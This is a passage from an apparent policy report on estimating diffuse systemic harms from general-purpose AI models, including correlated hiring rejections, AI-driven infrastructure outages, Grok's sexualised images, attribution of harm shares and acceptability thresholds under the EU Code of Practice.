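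The shock was a sudden rise in geopolitical tension that disrupted markets for ten working days. Firms received a daily narrative, including the default of a hedge fund, and paths for about 40 market variables. In the first round, each firm calculated its losses and described what it would do. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to the whole market and looked for contradictions between them. In the second round, the Bank made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' combined planned responses, and asked whether they would act differently.

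Combining the answers revealed problems that no firm could have known about on its own. Funds, insurers and pension schemes together faced about £94 billion in margin calls (demands for additional collateral). They met most of these easily by pledging assets they already held. But some then sold assets to rebuild their reserves, and others sold as a precaution while far from any limit. The sterling corporate bond market could not absorb so many sales at once, though the larger government bond market could. Many firms had also planned to borrow more from banks, but the banks did not intend to lend all of it.

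For AI in infrastructure, the steps might look like this.

| Step | The Bank's exercise | A version for the invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Common shock | Ten days of market turmoil | The model gives bad advice for six hours, or goes offline for a day |
| Each participant's response | Which assets it would sell, pledge or borrow against | Which services stop, how long staff can manage by hand, which backup they use |
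| Sum | Sales and borrowing across the whole market | Service lost, and demand for each backup |
| Second round | Firms reconsider after prices have fallen further | Operators reconsider after neighbours have failed and backups have filled up |

Suppose 40 of the 60 operators plan to switch to the same rival model if theirs goes offline, and the rival has spare capacity for only 15. Each plan looks adequate to the person who wrote it, but 25 of them will fail, and only someone who sees all the plans can find the mistake. The funds made the same mistake about borrowing from banks.

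The format has weaknesses, most of which the Bank of England acknowledges. Firms describe what they expect to do, but they may act differently in a real crisis. The sample leans towards large firms. The results also depend on the starting date, 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders in one important market; within a year they had become large borrowers. Operators' use of AI could change as fast, since a vendor can switch models without its customers doing anything. The exercise also gives no probability for the shock.

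### AI and correlated trading

Central banks have begun to apply this thinking to AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a British parliamentary committee, Breeden (2026) described work on simulations to find out when AI trading agents might "herd", meaning buy or sell together and so worsen a crisis. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, announced such a simulation with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* page, agents based on language models will act as portfolio managers in an artificial market.

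It is unclear whether a thousand agents built on the same model would all sell the same bond after reading the same news. In laboratory experiments, language models have sometimes followed the crowd less than people do, though their instructions can change that. A shared model is therefore a reason to test for herding rather than assume it.

Officials have become more concerned during 2026. Breeden's letter in April said that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would pose systemic risk, and the June speech said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Business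 Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee has examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that AI is deepening the connections between firms "through common technologies and providers".

However, the next practical test seems likely to focus on attacks. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience, which concerns sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause. According to Breeden's letter, the two AI scenarios that an industry taskforce has published for British financial firms also involve attackers. An attack can be a common shock, and firms may recover from it in much the same way. But a test that starts with an intruder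 will not show what happens when every assistant makes the same mistake without an attacker causing it.

### What an AI provider cannot see

A provider that tried to copy the Bank of England's exercise would lack most of the information it needed. It knows which companies hold accounts and how heavily they use the model, but it usually does not know that one of them sells an alarm assistant to waterworks, whether a person has to approve the assistant's advice, or which hospital depends on which waterworks. The Bank, by contrast, could choose participants that accounted for over 60% of trading in British government bonds, and it worked with three other regulators.

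Operators would have to disclose more, but probably not to the provider. A waterworks has good reason not to tell a software company, perhaps a foreign one, how long it can last without its pumps. Rival providers would hesitate to reveal their spare capacity to each other. A neutral body has to collect this information in confidence, and regulators for energy, water, telecoms and health are better placed to do this than the AI Office, which supervises models. The provider would describe realistic shocks, including how long its outages last, how many customers receive an update in the first hour, and which errors its tests have found in all versions of the model.

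Even in finance, the arrangements are incomplete. British law allows the Treasury to designate a technology supplier as a critical third party, which brings the supplier under financial regulators' oversight. According to Breeden's letter, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers by April 2026, although it was gathering evidence to do so.

A provider preparing a release next month can't wait for all this. It can use its contracts to require vendors to report whether they sell to critical sectors and whether their products act without approval. It can also run a small version of the exercise with those vendors and a few willing operators. It can then state the scenario's unknowns as conditions, for example that the harm becomes severe if more than 50 operators depend on the model and a fifth of them let it act without approval. Anyone who later learns the true numbers can check whether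 the conditions hold.

The exercise should also cover the provider's own emergency measures. Breeden raises the possibility of "kill switches" that would stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In the storm, the equivalent would be to withdraw the new version from everyone as soon as the first reports arrived. That would stop the bad advice, but it would leave the 48 operators who had overruled it without help in sorting thousands of alarms in the middle of the night. The provider would do better to keep the previous version running so that it could switch operators back within minutes.

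## Worked scenario: discrimination and other rights harms at scale

In the storm, every operator knew when its own service had stopped. But when many employers screen job applicants with the same model, each sees only its own rejections, so nobody sees when all of them have rejected the same applicant. A scenario for this harm therefore has to follow one applicant across many employers, because an audit covers thousands of applicants but only one employer.

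### One bookkeeper and ten employers

Suppose a bookkeeper aged 54 loses her job and applies to ten firms in her region. The firms bought recruitment software from six vendors, all of which build on the same model. The model scores each CV against the job advertisement, and the software rejects the lower half before a recruiter looks at it. Her degree dates from 1994, and the model scores such CVs slightly lower than identical ones with a recent date. She falls just below the line ten times. (The people and figures are invented.)

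She receives ten rejection emails and concludes that her skills are out of date. Each firm checks its software once a year and finds that it wrongly rejects about one in ten good applicants, no more than its recruiters used to. The provider could find the pattern, but it doesn't know that these ten firms use its model to screen CVs.

To see how large such a harm could be, suppose a million people apply to all ten employers and each employer rejects half of them:

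number rejected by all = N × [s × r + (1 − s) × r^k]

Here N is the number of applicants, r the share that each employer rejects, k the number of employers, and s the share of applicants who face the same filter at every employer. The other applicants face independent decisions. If all decisions are independent (s = 0), every employer rejects about 977 of the same people. If all applicants face the same filter (s = 1), that number is 500,000. If a fifth of them do (s = 0.2), it is about 100,800, of whom 100,000 are in that fifth. Each employer rejects 500,000 people in all three cases, so no employer can use its own figures to tell which case it is in.

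The formula assumes that everyone applies everywhere, that all employers reject the same share, that the shared filter always gives the same person the same answer, and that the other decisions are independent of one another. The total also depends on who makes up the fifth. If each applicant instead meets the shared filter at two of the ten employers, eight independent chances remain, and the total is much smaller.

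| Employers that share a filter | People whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| None | 977 |
| 2 | 1,953 |
| 5 | 15,625 |
| 8 | 125,000 |
| 10 | 500,000 |

Each additional employer that joins doubles the number. A model with a fifth of the national market may therefore cause little harm of this kind if its customers are spread evenly, but a great deal if they include every firm that hires bookkeepers in one region.

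Independence is the weakest assumption, because some applicants are better than others. Suppose employers reject strong applicants 20% of the time and weak ones 80% of the time, and that half the applicants are strong. Each employer still rejects half of all applicants, but even without shared software, all ten employers reject about 53,700 people, nearly all of them weak applicants. The writer should therefore count only people who could do the job. If 200,000 of the million are well qualified and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them, practically nobody would be rejected by all ten if the errors were independent, but 20,000 people would be if the employers shared the same errors. Every employer would still report an error rate of 10%.

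### Whether the same people lose everywhere

The best evidence from real applicants concerns pymetrics, a vendor that assesses people with short online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The vendor's models advised against 41.8% of applications on average. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all four, and among those who applied to ten, 4% failed at all ten. If each position had independently rejected the average share, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%.

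These people were suited to some jobs. When the vendor, pymetrics, ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant passed 52. They may have been rejected repeatedly partly because pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for every application, so one poor performance could hurt someone's chances with several employers.

Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every firm ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers designed those applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Pymetrics had no outside measure of how good its applicants were, so some of the excess is probably justified.

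Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that buying language models from different companies helps employers avoid the problem less than one would expect. They compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had built the models. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as rated by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm.

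Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked where this agreement comes from. They tested ten models from ten developers before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Each model repeatedly chose between two synthetic candidates for a vacancy in one of 76 occupations. Before post-training, 5.6% of candidates were usually passed over by at least nine of the ten models. Post-training raised that share to 17.3%.

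| Study | Who counts as shut out | Observed | If decisions were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, 2026 | People who fail in all ten applications | 4% | About 0.02% |
| Kim and colleagues | People outside the top quarter at all 20 firms | About 20% | 0.3% |
| Bone and colleagues | Candidates whom at least nine of ten models pass over | 17.3% | About 1% |

Most of the increase that Bone and colleagues found came from post-trained models giving more weight to skills and experience, and so agreeing more about who was weaker, rather than from bias against any group. The differences between groups are more worrying, because the models shut out 20.1% of older candidates but only 14.5% of younger ones, although versions of a profile differed only in age, race and sex. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training, so the bookkeeper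 might have done little better if her ten employers had used ten different models. The tests used fairly small open models and short profiles instead of full CVs, so they make the bookkeeper's case plausible without showing how common it is.

A writer should also not assume which group a model will disadvantage. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The 2023 model GPT-3.5 invited applicants with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often. Every model from 2024 or later either treated both groups alike or favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. Most also favoured women. Because both profiles in a pair had the same age, the test could not detect a bias against older people, so a provider that had repeated only this audit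 might have approved the model that rejected the bookkeeper.

### Measuring the overlap

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of this overlap that a provider can calculate directly: the share of people who fail everywhere, divided by the share expected from multiplying the separate failure rates. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. In the invented case where a fifth of applicants face the shared filter, the ratio is about 103.

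Their experiments give reason not to guess the ratio from a list of suppliers. Classifiers trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than classifiers trained on different samples, though their accuracy was almost identical. Sharing a base model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, the failures of systems built on a common model overlapped less than those of systems trained from scratch, and the amount of overlap clearly depended on how the model was adapted. The overlap was also larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups can miss it. The models were small by current standards, but the six vendors' rejections in the scenario could likewise be more or less alike depending on how each vendor adapts the same model.

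To test this, the provider could collect CVs that experienced recruiters consider good, run each through its model with the vendors' own instructions for ten different vacancies, and count how many are rejected for all ten. Running the same CVs through rival models would show whether applicants could avoid repeated rejection by applying to firms that use a different model.

Looking only for overlap can miss disparities at individual positions. At pymetrics, the overall pass rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, above the 80% threshold below which American regulators may investigate. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that about a quarter of Black applicants' applications had gone to positions that fell below the threshold. A provider needs figures for each position as well as for each person across positions, because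 a single average can hide both problems.

### Whether anyone ends up without a job

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that a shared hiring algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If a hundred people compete for ninety jobs, ten go without, whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. An applicant rejected by one firm may also still be hired by the next firm using the same algorithm, because the first firm's top choice is no longer available. They add that bias may be easier to find and remove when every outcome depends on a single algorithm.

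Simulations by Kim and colleagues support part of this. When every firm used the same model, the applicants who found a job got one they liked better, because those the model favoured received several offers and could choose. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances, compared with a sevenfold increase if the firms had decided at random. A shared model can therefore help people who have no time to apply widely.

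The objection is right about the total. Other people will have taken the jobs, so a scenario should not present the 20,000 good applicants with ten rejections as 20,000 additional unemployed. But it matters who is out of work and for how long. Suppose one in ten people fails to find work each year and everyone has to apply again the next year. If chance decides separately each year, one person in 100,000 will fail five years running, whereas if the same filter decides every year, one in ten will. The unemployment rate is the same in both cases, but a person who is out of work for five years may never recover.

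Employers can lose too, which helps to show an effect on the Union market. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that take turns to hire one person each. If both use the same ranking, the second firm gets that ranking's second choice. If the second firm makes its own judgement, it gets the first choice of a new ranking, unless that person has already been hired. Under fairly general conditions, a second opinion of equal quality improves hiring, so a shared algorithm must be more accurate than human judgement by some margin before the firms benefit from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under these conditions, some algorithms are accurate enough for each firm to prefer them but not accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion. Both firms then adopt the algorithm and together hire worse people than they would have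 using their own judgement. The result is theoretical and not tested on hiring data, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would still improve hiring.

One remedy, which Hedden and Raghavan report that the philosopher Kathleen Creel favours, is for firms to add some randomness to their decisions. If each of the ten employers let through a random tenth of the people below its line, the number of good applicants rejected by all ten would fall from 20,000 to about 7,000. But each employer would have 50,000 more CVs to consider, most of them from weaker candidates, so few would do this voluntarily.

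### Who answers for separate decisions

A lawsuit in California shows how hard it is to assign responsibility. Job applicants accuse Workday, whose software helps employers screen candidates, of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It told the court that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored these applicants. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge has let claims under California law proceed. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated.

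A provider of a general-purpose model is one step further from employers than Workday is, because vendors sit between them. That distance may protect the provider in court, but the scenario writer should still record what each party could change. An employer can have a recruiter read some of the rejected CVs, a vendor can remove graduation dates before the model sees them, and the provider can correct the model for all six vendors at once.

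### When thousands of users do the harm

The people who caused the harm are easier to describe in the case of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* recounts how users turned ordinary photographs of women, politicians and reportedly minors into sexualised images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users of the social network X could do this with a short written request in late 2025 and early 2026. Vergnolle puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

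The actor-and-pathway format works for each picture, which involves a user with a motive, a photograph, a request and a victim. It is less helpful for deciding how to reduce the total. Suppose 50,000 users make two images each. Suspending 500 of them would prevent 1% of the images. Having the model refuse 95% of requests would prevent 95%, or about 63% if a third of the refused users find a way round the refusals. The scenario writer therefore has to estimate how many users will do so. In June 2026, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* reported that guides to evading xAI's January restrictions were circulating publicly, and that Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still on Grok's website.

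The companies and their critics disagree about who is responsible. In January, X warned that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences (quoted in Indonesia Tribune, 2026, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*). In July, xAI sued a user for the first time while defending itself against plaintiffs who held the company responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). In November, two American attorneys general blamed the companies' design choices and lack of safeguards (AsiaOne, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*). Users and companies can both be at fault, but a scenario should give most space to the design, because a different product could have prevented most of the images, while removing any one user would hardly have changed the total.

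The design includes how the images spread. Hacker and colleagues call Grok on X a "nearly perfect example" of the risk from building a model into a platform, because the same service could both make an image and show it to others. A scenario that ended when the model produced the image would leave out much of the harm.

The EU's ban on nudification apps, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, gives a scenario about them a firm starting point that one about hiring lacks. These images are never a normal by-product of a useful service, whereas every employer with more applicants than jobs has to reject someone. Each image is also evidence of the harm, but a single rejection email doesn't show that nine other employers made the same mistake. Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve against more contested harms if they cannot enforce the Digital Services Act in a case of child sexual abuse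 material. Discrimination that can be detected only by comparing ten employers would be a much harder case.

### Starting from the right at stake

A writer can also begin with a right and the people who hold it, then look for a model that might infringe it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds including age and protects the right to engage in work. The bookkeeper would experience an infringement as a year without an interview, so the hiring scenario needs to count people rather than decisions.

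Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, what specific harms they may suffer, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, so most private employers are exempt. The amendment that introduced the nudification ban also postponed the Act's duties for hiring systems to December 2027.

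If two of the bookkeeper's ten employers were a city council and a public hospital, they would have to complete the assessment. Both might name older applicants as a group at risk and describe how a recruiter reviews doubtful cases. But each would assess its own use of the software, and Article 27's list of required information does not include how many other employers rely on the same model. This could be simple to fix, because organisations must send their results to a market surveillance authority and the AI Office must provide a template for them. If the template had a field for the name of the underlying model, the authority could see where use was concentrated, at least among the employers the duty covers.

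The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a broader, voluntary method called HUDERIA in November 2024. Assessors study the context in which people will use an AI system, consult those it may affect, assess the harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and plan how to reduce it. They consider the harm's probability as well as its severity, which depends on how serious it is for a person, how many people it reaches and whether it is reversible. For the bookkeeper, the severity depends on whether they assess one rejection or all ten together, because one is a disappointment but ten may end a career. HUDERIA is meant for individual systems in their context, but it is therefore more useful for this harm if the provider applies it to its model across all the employers that use it.

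Both formats require the writer to name the people who may be harmed, which reporting an error rate does not. But they can miss harms that match no recognised right. If the model had marked the bookkeeper down for an unusual page layout, she would have received the same ten rejections even if she belonged to no protected group. Bommasani and colleagues point out that agencies may have no authority to investigate such cases. A writer who starts from rights should add a question about people who are rejected everywhere for no good reason.

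### Asking the public to write scenarios

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos ask members of the public to write scenarios themselves, whereas consultation usually asks affected people to comment on risks that experts have already listed. In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 people in the United States wrote short fictional stories about how personal chatbots might benefit or harm individuals and society, and explained why those effects mattered to them. The researchers then compared the stories with the writers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI. In another study, 119 people, including news consumers, content creators and technology developers, wrote scenarios about AI in the news, which made it possible to compare what each group expected.

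Writers describe consequences in the order a person would experience them, which is the main attraction of this approach for a diffuse harm. A bookkeeper might write that she removed the dates from her CV, then stopped applying for jobs she could do, and finally took work that needed no qualifications. None of this would appear in an employer's audit, and the second step would improve the audit's results, because the software cannot wrongly reject someone who no longer applies. Outsiders also notice gaps in procedures, as civil society staff did in the Dutch welfare study.

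A hundred stories cannot establish how common a harm is, and they may miss it altogether. If one person in 200 has experienced a harm, there is a 59% chance that nobody in a random group of 106 has. Online samples also tend to leave out people with little access to the internet. Participants may repeat what they have read in the news, and Americans writing about chatbots may have different concerns from Europeans looking for work. A bigger sample would not solve the hardest problem. People who lose out to a shared filter usually don't know that it exists, so they can describe the rejections but not the cause.

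A provider could therefore invite people over 50 who have been looking for work for more than a year, and ask for their application records along with their stories. It could then run each CV through its model for the same vacancies, once with the graduation date and once without.

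## Estimating the risk, the model's share in it and what is acceptable

The provider could measure how much a graduation date lowers a CV's score by running each CV with and without the date. It would still have to estimate the harm across a whole labour market and decide whether to release the next version. Measure 3.4 of the Code covers the estimate, and Measure 4.1 covers the decision. Neither gives a method for separating one model's contribution from everything else that affects who gets a job.

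### Putting a number on a scenario

Under Measure 3.4, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". They have to use their findings from identifying and analysing the risk, along with any information from serious incidents. With a diffuse harm, some damage is often almost certain but its extent is unclear, so the worked scenarios ended in wide ranges, such as from almost no seats to one or two in the election.

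A single cell in a risk matrix cannot show such a range. As an invented example, suppose the provider of the chatbot that favours Blue makes these estimates.

| Votes moved by the lean | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 90% |
| At least 10,000 | 35% |
| At least 50,000 | 5% |

One analyst could enter this risk in the matrix as "likely, minor" and another as "unlikely, serious", and both would be correct. The Code also accepts "other adequate formats" and probability distributions, such as the rough one in the table. A provider can therefore count votes or people without inventing a value in euros for a vote.

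The choice of unit creates a problem later, because Measure 4.1 requires the provider to judge the model's overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately. Someone then has to decide whether a misallocated seat is worse than 20,000 good applicants being rejected ten times each. No estimation method can settle that, so the provider should record the judgement and who made it.

### Choosing the baseline

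Suppose that in 2026 a hypothetical country has 600,000 fewer white-collar jobs than projected from its pre-pandemic trend, and someone blames AI. The size of that gap depends as much on the projection as on the actual job count.

White-collar employment in this country has fallen by 250,000 since April 2023. An analyst who assumes no growth from that month will report 250,000 missing jobs, less than half the higher figure. The lower figure includes only jobs that disappeared, while the higher one also includes jobs that never appeared. The higher figure is more relevant to a young person looking for a first job, but estimating it requires an assumption about growth.

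Small errors in that assumption matter. If 20 million people hold white-collar jobs and the analyst's trend is too steep by half a percentage point a year, the error would amount to about 650,000 jobs after six and a half years, more than the gap itself.

Even a perfectly clear trend would not establish its cause. AI is a possible cause, especially if other kinds of employment kept growing, which would count against a general slump. But by April 2023 ChatGPT had been out for only five months, and few employers could have reorganised their work around it. Higher interest rates could also have discouraged hiring, and firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic could have been cutting back. Finding that employers had stopped hiring, rather than dismissed people, would not distinguish between these three explanations.

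Better evidence would come from comparing similar occupations, or similar firms, that adopted AI at different times. If AI is the cause, hiring should fall first where employers adopted it first. Providers could help because they know when each business customer started using their models and how heavily each one uses them.

A provider writing a scenario about jobs should therefore choose its baseline before it sees the result, give the estimate under at least one other baseline, and say which other possible causes it has not ruled out. It also has to say what the baseline leaves out, because a world without any AI is a very different comparison from a world without only one company's model.

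### One provider's share

Suppose AI causes 100 units of some harm, of which 20 come from the use of one provider's model. If the provider withdrew the model, 80% of its users would move to an equivalent one and the harm would follow them:

harm removed = own share × (1 − share of users who switch × harm of the substitute relative to the original)

With an equally harmful substitute, this is 20 × (1 − 0.8 × 1), or 4 units.

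Both 20 and 4 are correct. The figure of 20 is the harm that passes through the model. It is therefore the most harm the provider could remove by correcting the model, and the fairer basis for dividing the cost of research or compensation. The figure of 4 is the predicted reduction in harm if the model were withdrawn, which a provider or regulator needs to know before removing a useful product.

| Action | Harm removed |
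|---|---|
| Withdraw the model; substitutes are equally harmful | 4 |
| Withdraw it; substitutes are half as harmful | 12 |
| Withdraw it; substitutes are one and a half times as harmful | −4 (the harm grows) |
| Keep the model and halve the harm it does per user | 10 |

When the substitutes are no better, halving the model's harm per user reduces total harm by more than twice as much as withdrawing the model. So even if withdrawal would be pointless, that is not a reason to leave the model unfixed.

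Most of the harm can go uncounted when every provider uses the smaller figure. If five providers are each responsible for 20 of 100 units of harm, and each can show that its own withdrawal would remove only 4, their figures add up to 20 and leave out the other 80. All five could then declare the risk acceptable and change nothing, even though halving the harm per user at all five would remove 50 units.

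The Code refers to risks "stemming from the model", which could mean either figure. Analysts of attacks routinely subtract what the attacker could have done anyway, which supports using the smaller one. But they usually subtract what a search engine or a textbook would have provided. If the baseline also includes rival models of the same kind, each of the five providers can again excuse itself by pointing to the others. OpenAI's "net new" criterion avoids this because the test is whether anyone could cause the harm without any frontier AI, not just without OpenAI's model. For diffuse harms, a signatory should base its decision on the larger figure and use the smaller one to choose between remedies.

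This arithmetic assumes that the contributions add up to the total harm, which they sometimes don't. When all ten employers in the hiring scenario share one filter, 500,000 people are shut out of all ten. If any one employer drops the filter, that number falls by 250,000. By this measure, the ten employers' contributions add up to 2.5 million, five times the total harm. In such cases a provider can still report how much of the market uses its model and what effect a given change would have, but it cannot divide the harm among the participants.

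### Asking experts

Providers may ask experts to estimate inputs that cannot be measured before a decision is due. One established technique is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind on AI risks. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 people completed. The study covered 24 risk domains, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each domain, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of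 democracy. Experts rated each domain twice, once for business as usual and once for a world with "pragmatic" and cost-effective mitigations.

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. The table shows the five domains with the highest expected severity and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Domain | Business as usual | With mitigations |
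|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Diffuse harms rank surprisingly high among these risks. The definition of false information includes errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, so its place in the top five doesn't depend on an attacker. Five domains stayed above 10% even with mitigations, and three of them (power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment) have many contributors. A signatory would need a good reason to leave all of these off its list.

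The percentages themselves support much weaker conclusions. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They add that AI risk specialists may be more worried than other people and tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but for much larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths. The estimate for environmental harm also rests on ratings from only 34 experts.

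The threshold is a particular problem for diffuse harms. $100 billion is about $12 for each person in the world, so a small overcharge on everyone's shopping could qualify. But the scale given to the experts described the same level as "economic collapse", so experts who relied on the number would have been estimating a quite different event from those who relied on the description.

Combining the results would also be a mistake. If 18 catastrophes each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The experts never estimated the chance of at least one, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that it is high, because the outcomes are probably correlated. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most risk frameworks. That is true of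 a well-founded 10%, but these averages are weak support for such a strong conclusion.

A signatory can use the study as part of the background information gathered under Measure 3.1, which lists expert panels among its suggested sources. The study cannot replace the estimate under Measure 3.4, because the experts rated the effects of all AI and a signatory has to assess one model. The AI Office's advisers will know the study's limits well, since two of its co-authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, are chair and vice-chair of the AI Act's scientific panel (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

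Experts are likely to be more useful on a narrow question. A provider could ask twenty researchers what share of voters would follow a chatbot's advice to choose Blue over Teal, then run the experiment and see whose estimate was closest. When it later needs an estimate but has no time for an experiment, it can rely on the researchers who did best.

### Deciding what is acceptable

Measure 4.1 uses a set of tiers by default. Each tier must refer to a model's capabilities and may also include its tendencies, a risk estimate or another suitable metric. Capabilities are an awkward basis for judging the risk from the lean in voting advice, since a model can become more capable without leaning any further, and the harm can grow tenfold because ten times as many people ask for advice. For a risk outside the four specified ones, the signatory can define other criteria if tiers are "not suitable".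 It must then describe them in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages risk, and justify why meeting them makes the risk acceptable.

Harmful manipulation is one of the four, so a provider that puts the lean under that heading must use tiers. It could still define a tier that takes account of reach. For example, the tier might begin when ordinary conversations with the model change the vote of at least 2% of those who ask for advice, and more than a million voters ask. The first condition concerns a capability and the second is an additional metric. A provider that puts the lean under democratic processes instead does not have to use tiers. It can have sound reasons for that choice, but a reviewer should ask for them.

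Whatever the criterion, the signatory has to add a safety margin. Suppose it accepts a chatbot that wrongly recommends a large political party to at most 5% of the people who ask, and a test on 3,000 voter profiles gives 4.6%. The sampling error is about plus or minus 0.75 percentage points, so the true figure could be 5.3% and the model should not pass. To be reasonably sure of staying under 5%, the signatory would need a result of about 4.2% or lower. Samwald and colleagues also want the margin to cover changes after the assessment, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and safeguards that stop working. Sampling error is the easiest of these to calculate and may well be the smallest.

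The Code doesn't specify how to choose a limit such as 5%. One approach is to compare the model with what people used before, such as an online voting questionnaire or a nurse on the telephone. But a limit also expresses how much harm some people may suffer for the benefit of others, a question with no correct answer for experts to converge on. The Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method, may be more suitable here because it is designed to map disagreement. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used it in *Governing rapid technological change* with 29 European policymakers, researchers and others, who considered greater citizen participation in AI governance desirable but unlikely. A provider could make such participation slightly more likely by including voters, or job applicants over 50, when it sets its limits.

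Slow harms can be easier to foresee before they become unacceptable. Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to act if a risk is unacceptable, or if the signatory can reasonably foresee that it will soon become so. If use of the chatbot doubles every year and the limit is two doublings away, the provider cannot wait until use reaches the limit. The meaning of "soon" remains open, and a provider might reasonably take it to mean before the next major release.

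### Signs to watch after release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model once it is on the market by gathering information about its "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Read literally, the "and/or" would allow a provider to ignore effects. But monitoring is meant to establish whether the risk could have become unacceptable, and for a diffuse harm nobody can tell without looking at effects, or at least at use. Suggested methods include user feedback, regular talks with affected groups, support for outside research, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs.

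The signs in the table come from the scenarios in earlier sections. The limits are examples.

| Sign | Limit | How the provider finds out | Wording in the Code that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters wrongly steered to a large party | 5% of those who ask | Weighted test profiles for each version | "Propensities" |
| People who ask for voting advice in the month before an election | 1 million | Analysis of logs | Material change in "use" |
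| Critical operators that let the model act without approval | 10 | Reports from vendors | Material change in "integrations" |
| Good CVs rejected for all ten vacancies | Twice the number expected by chance | The same CVs run through each version | "Propensities" |
| Officials' scores when tested without the model | 95% of the original score after a year | A joint study with a few offices | "Effects" |

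All five are measurable, as Measure 4.1 requires tiers to be. None is a capability, so they cannot replace tiers for the four specified risks. The second and third will always be incomplete, because the provider can hardly see other companies' products. Officials' scores arrive a year too late for the first release decision, but in time for the next one.

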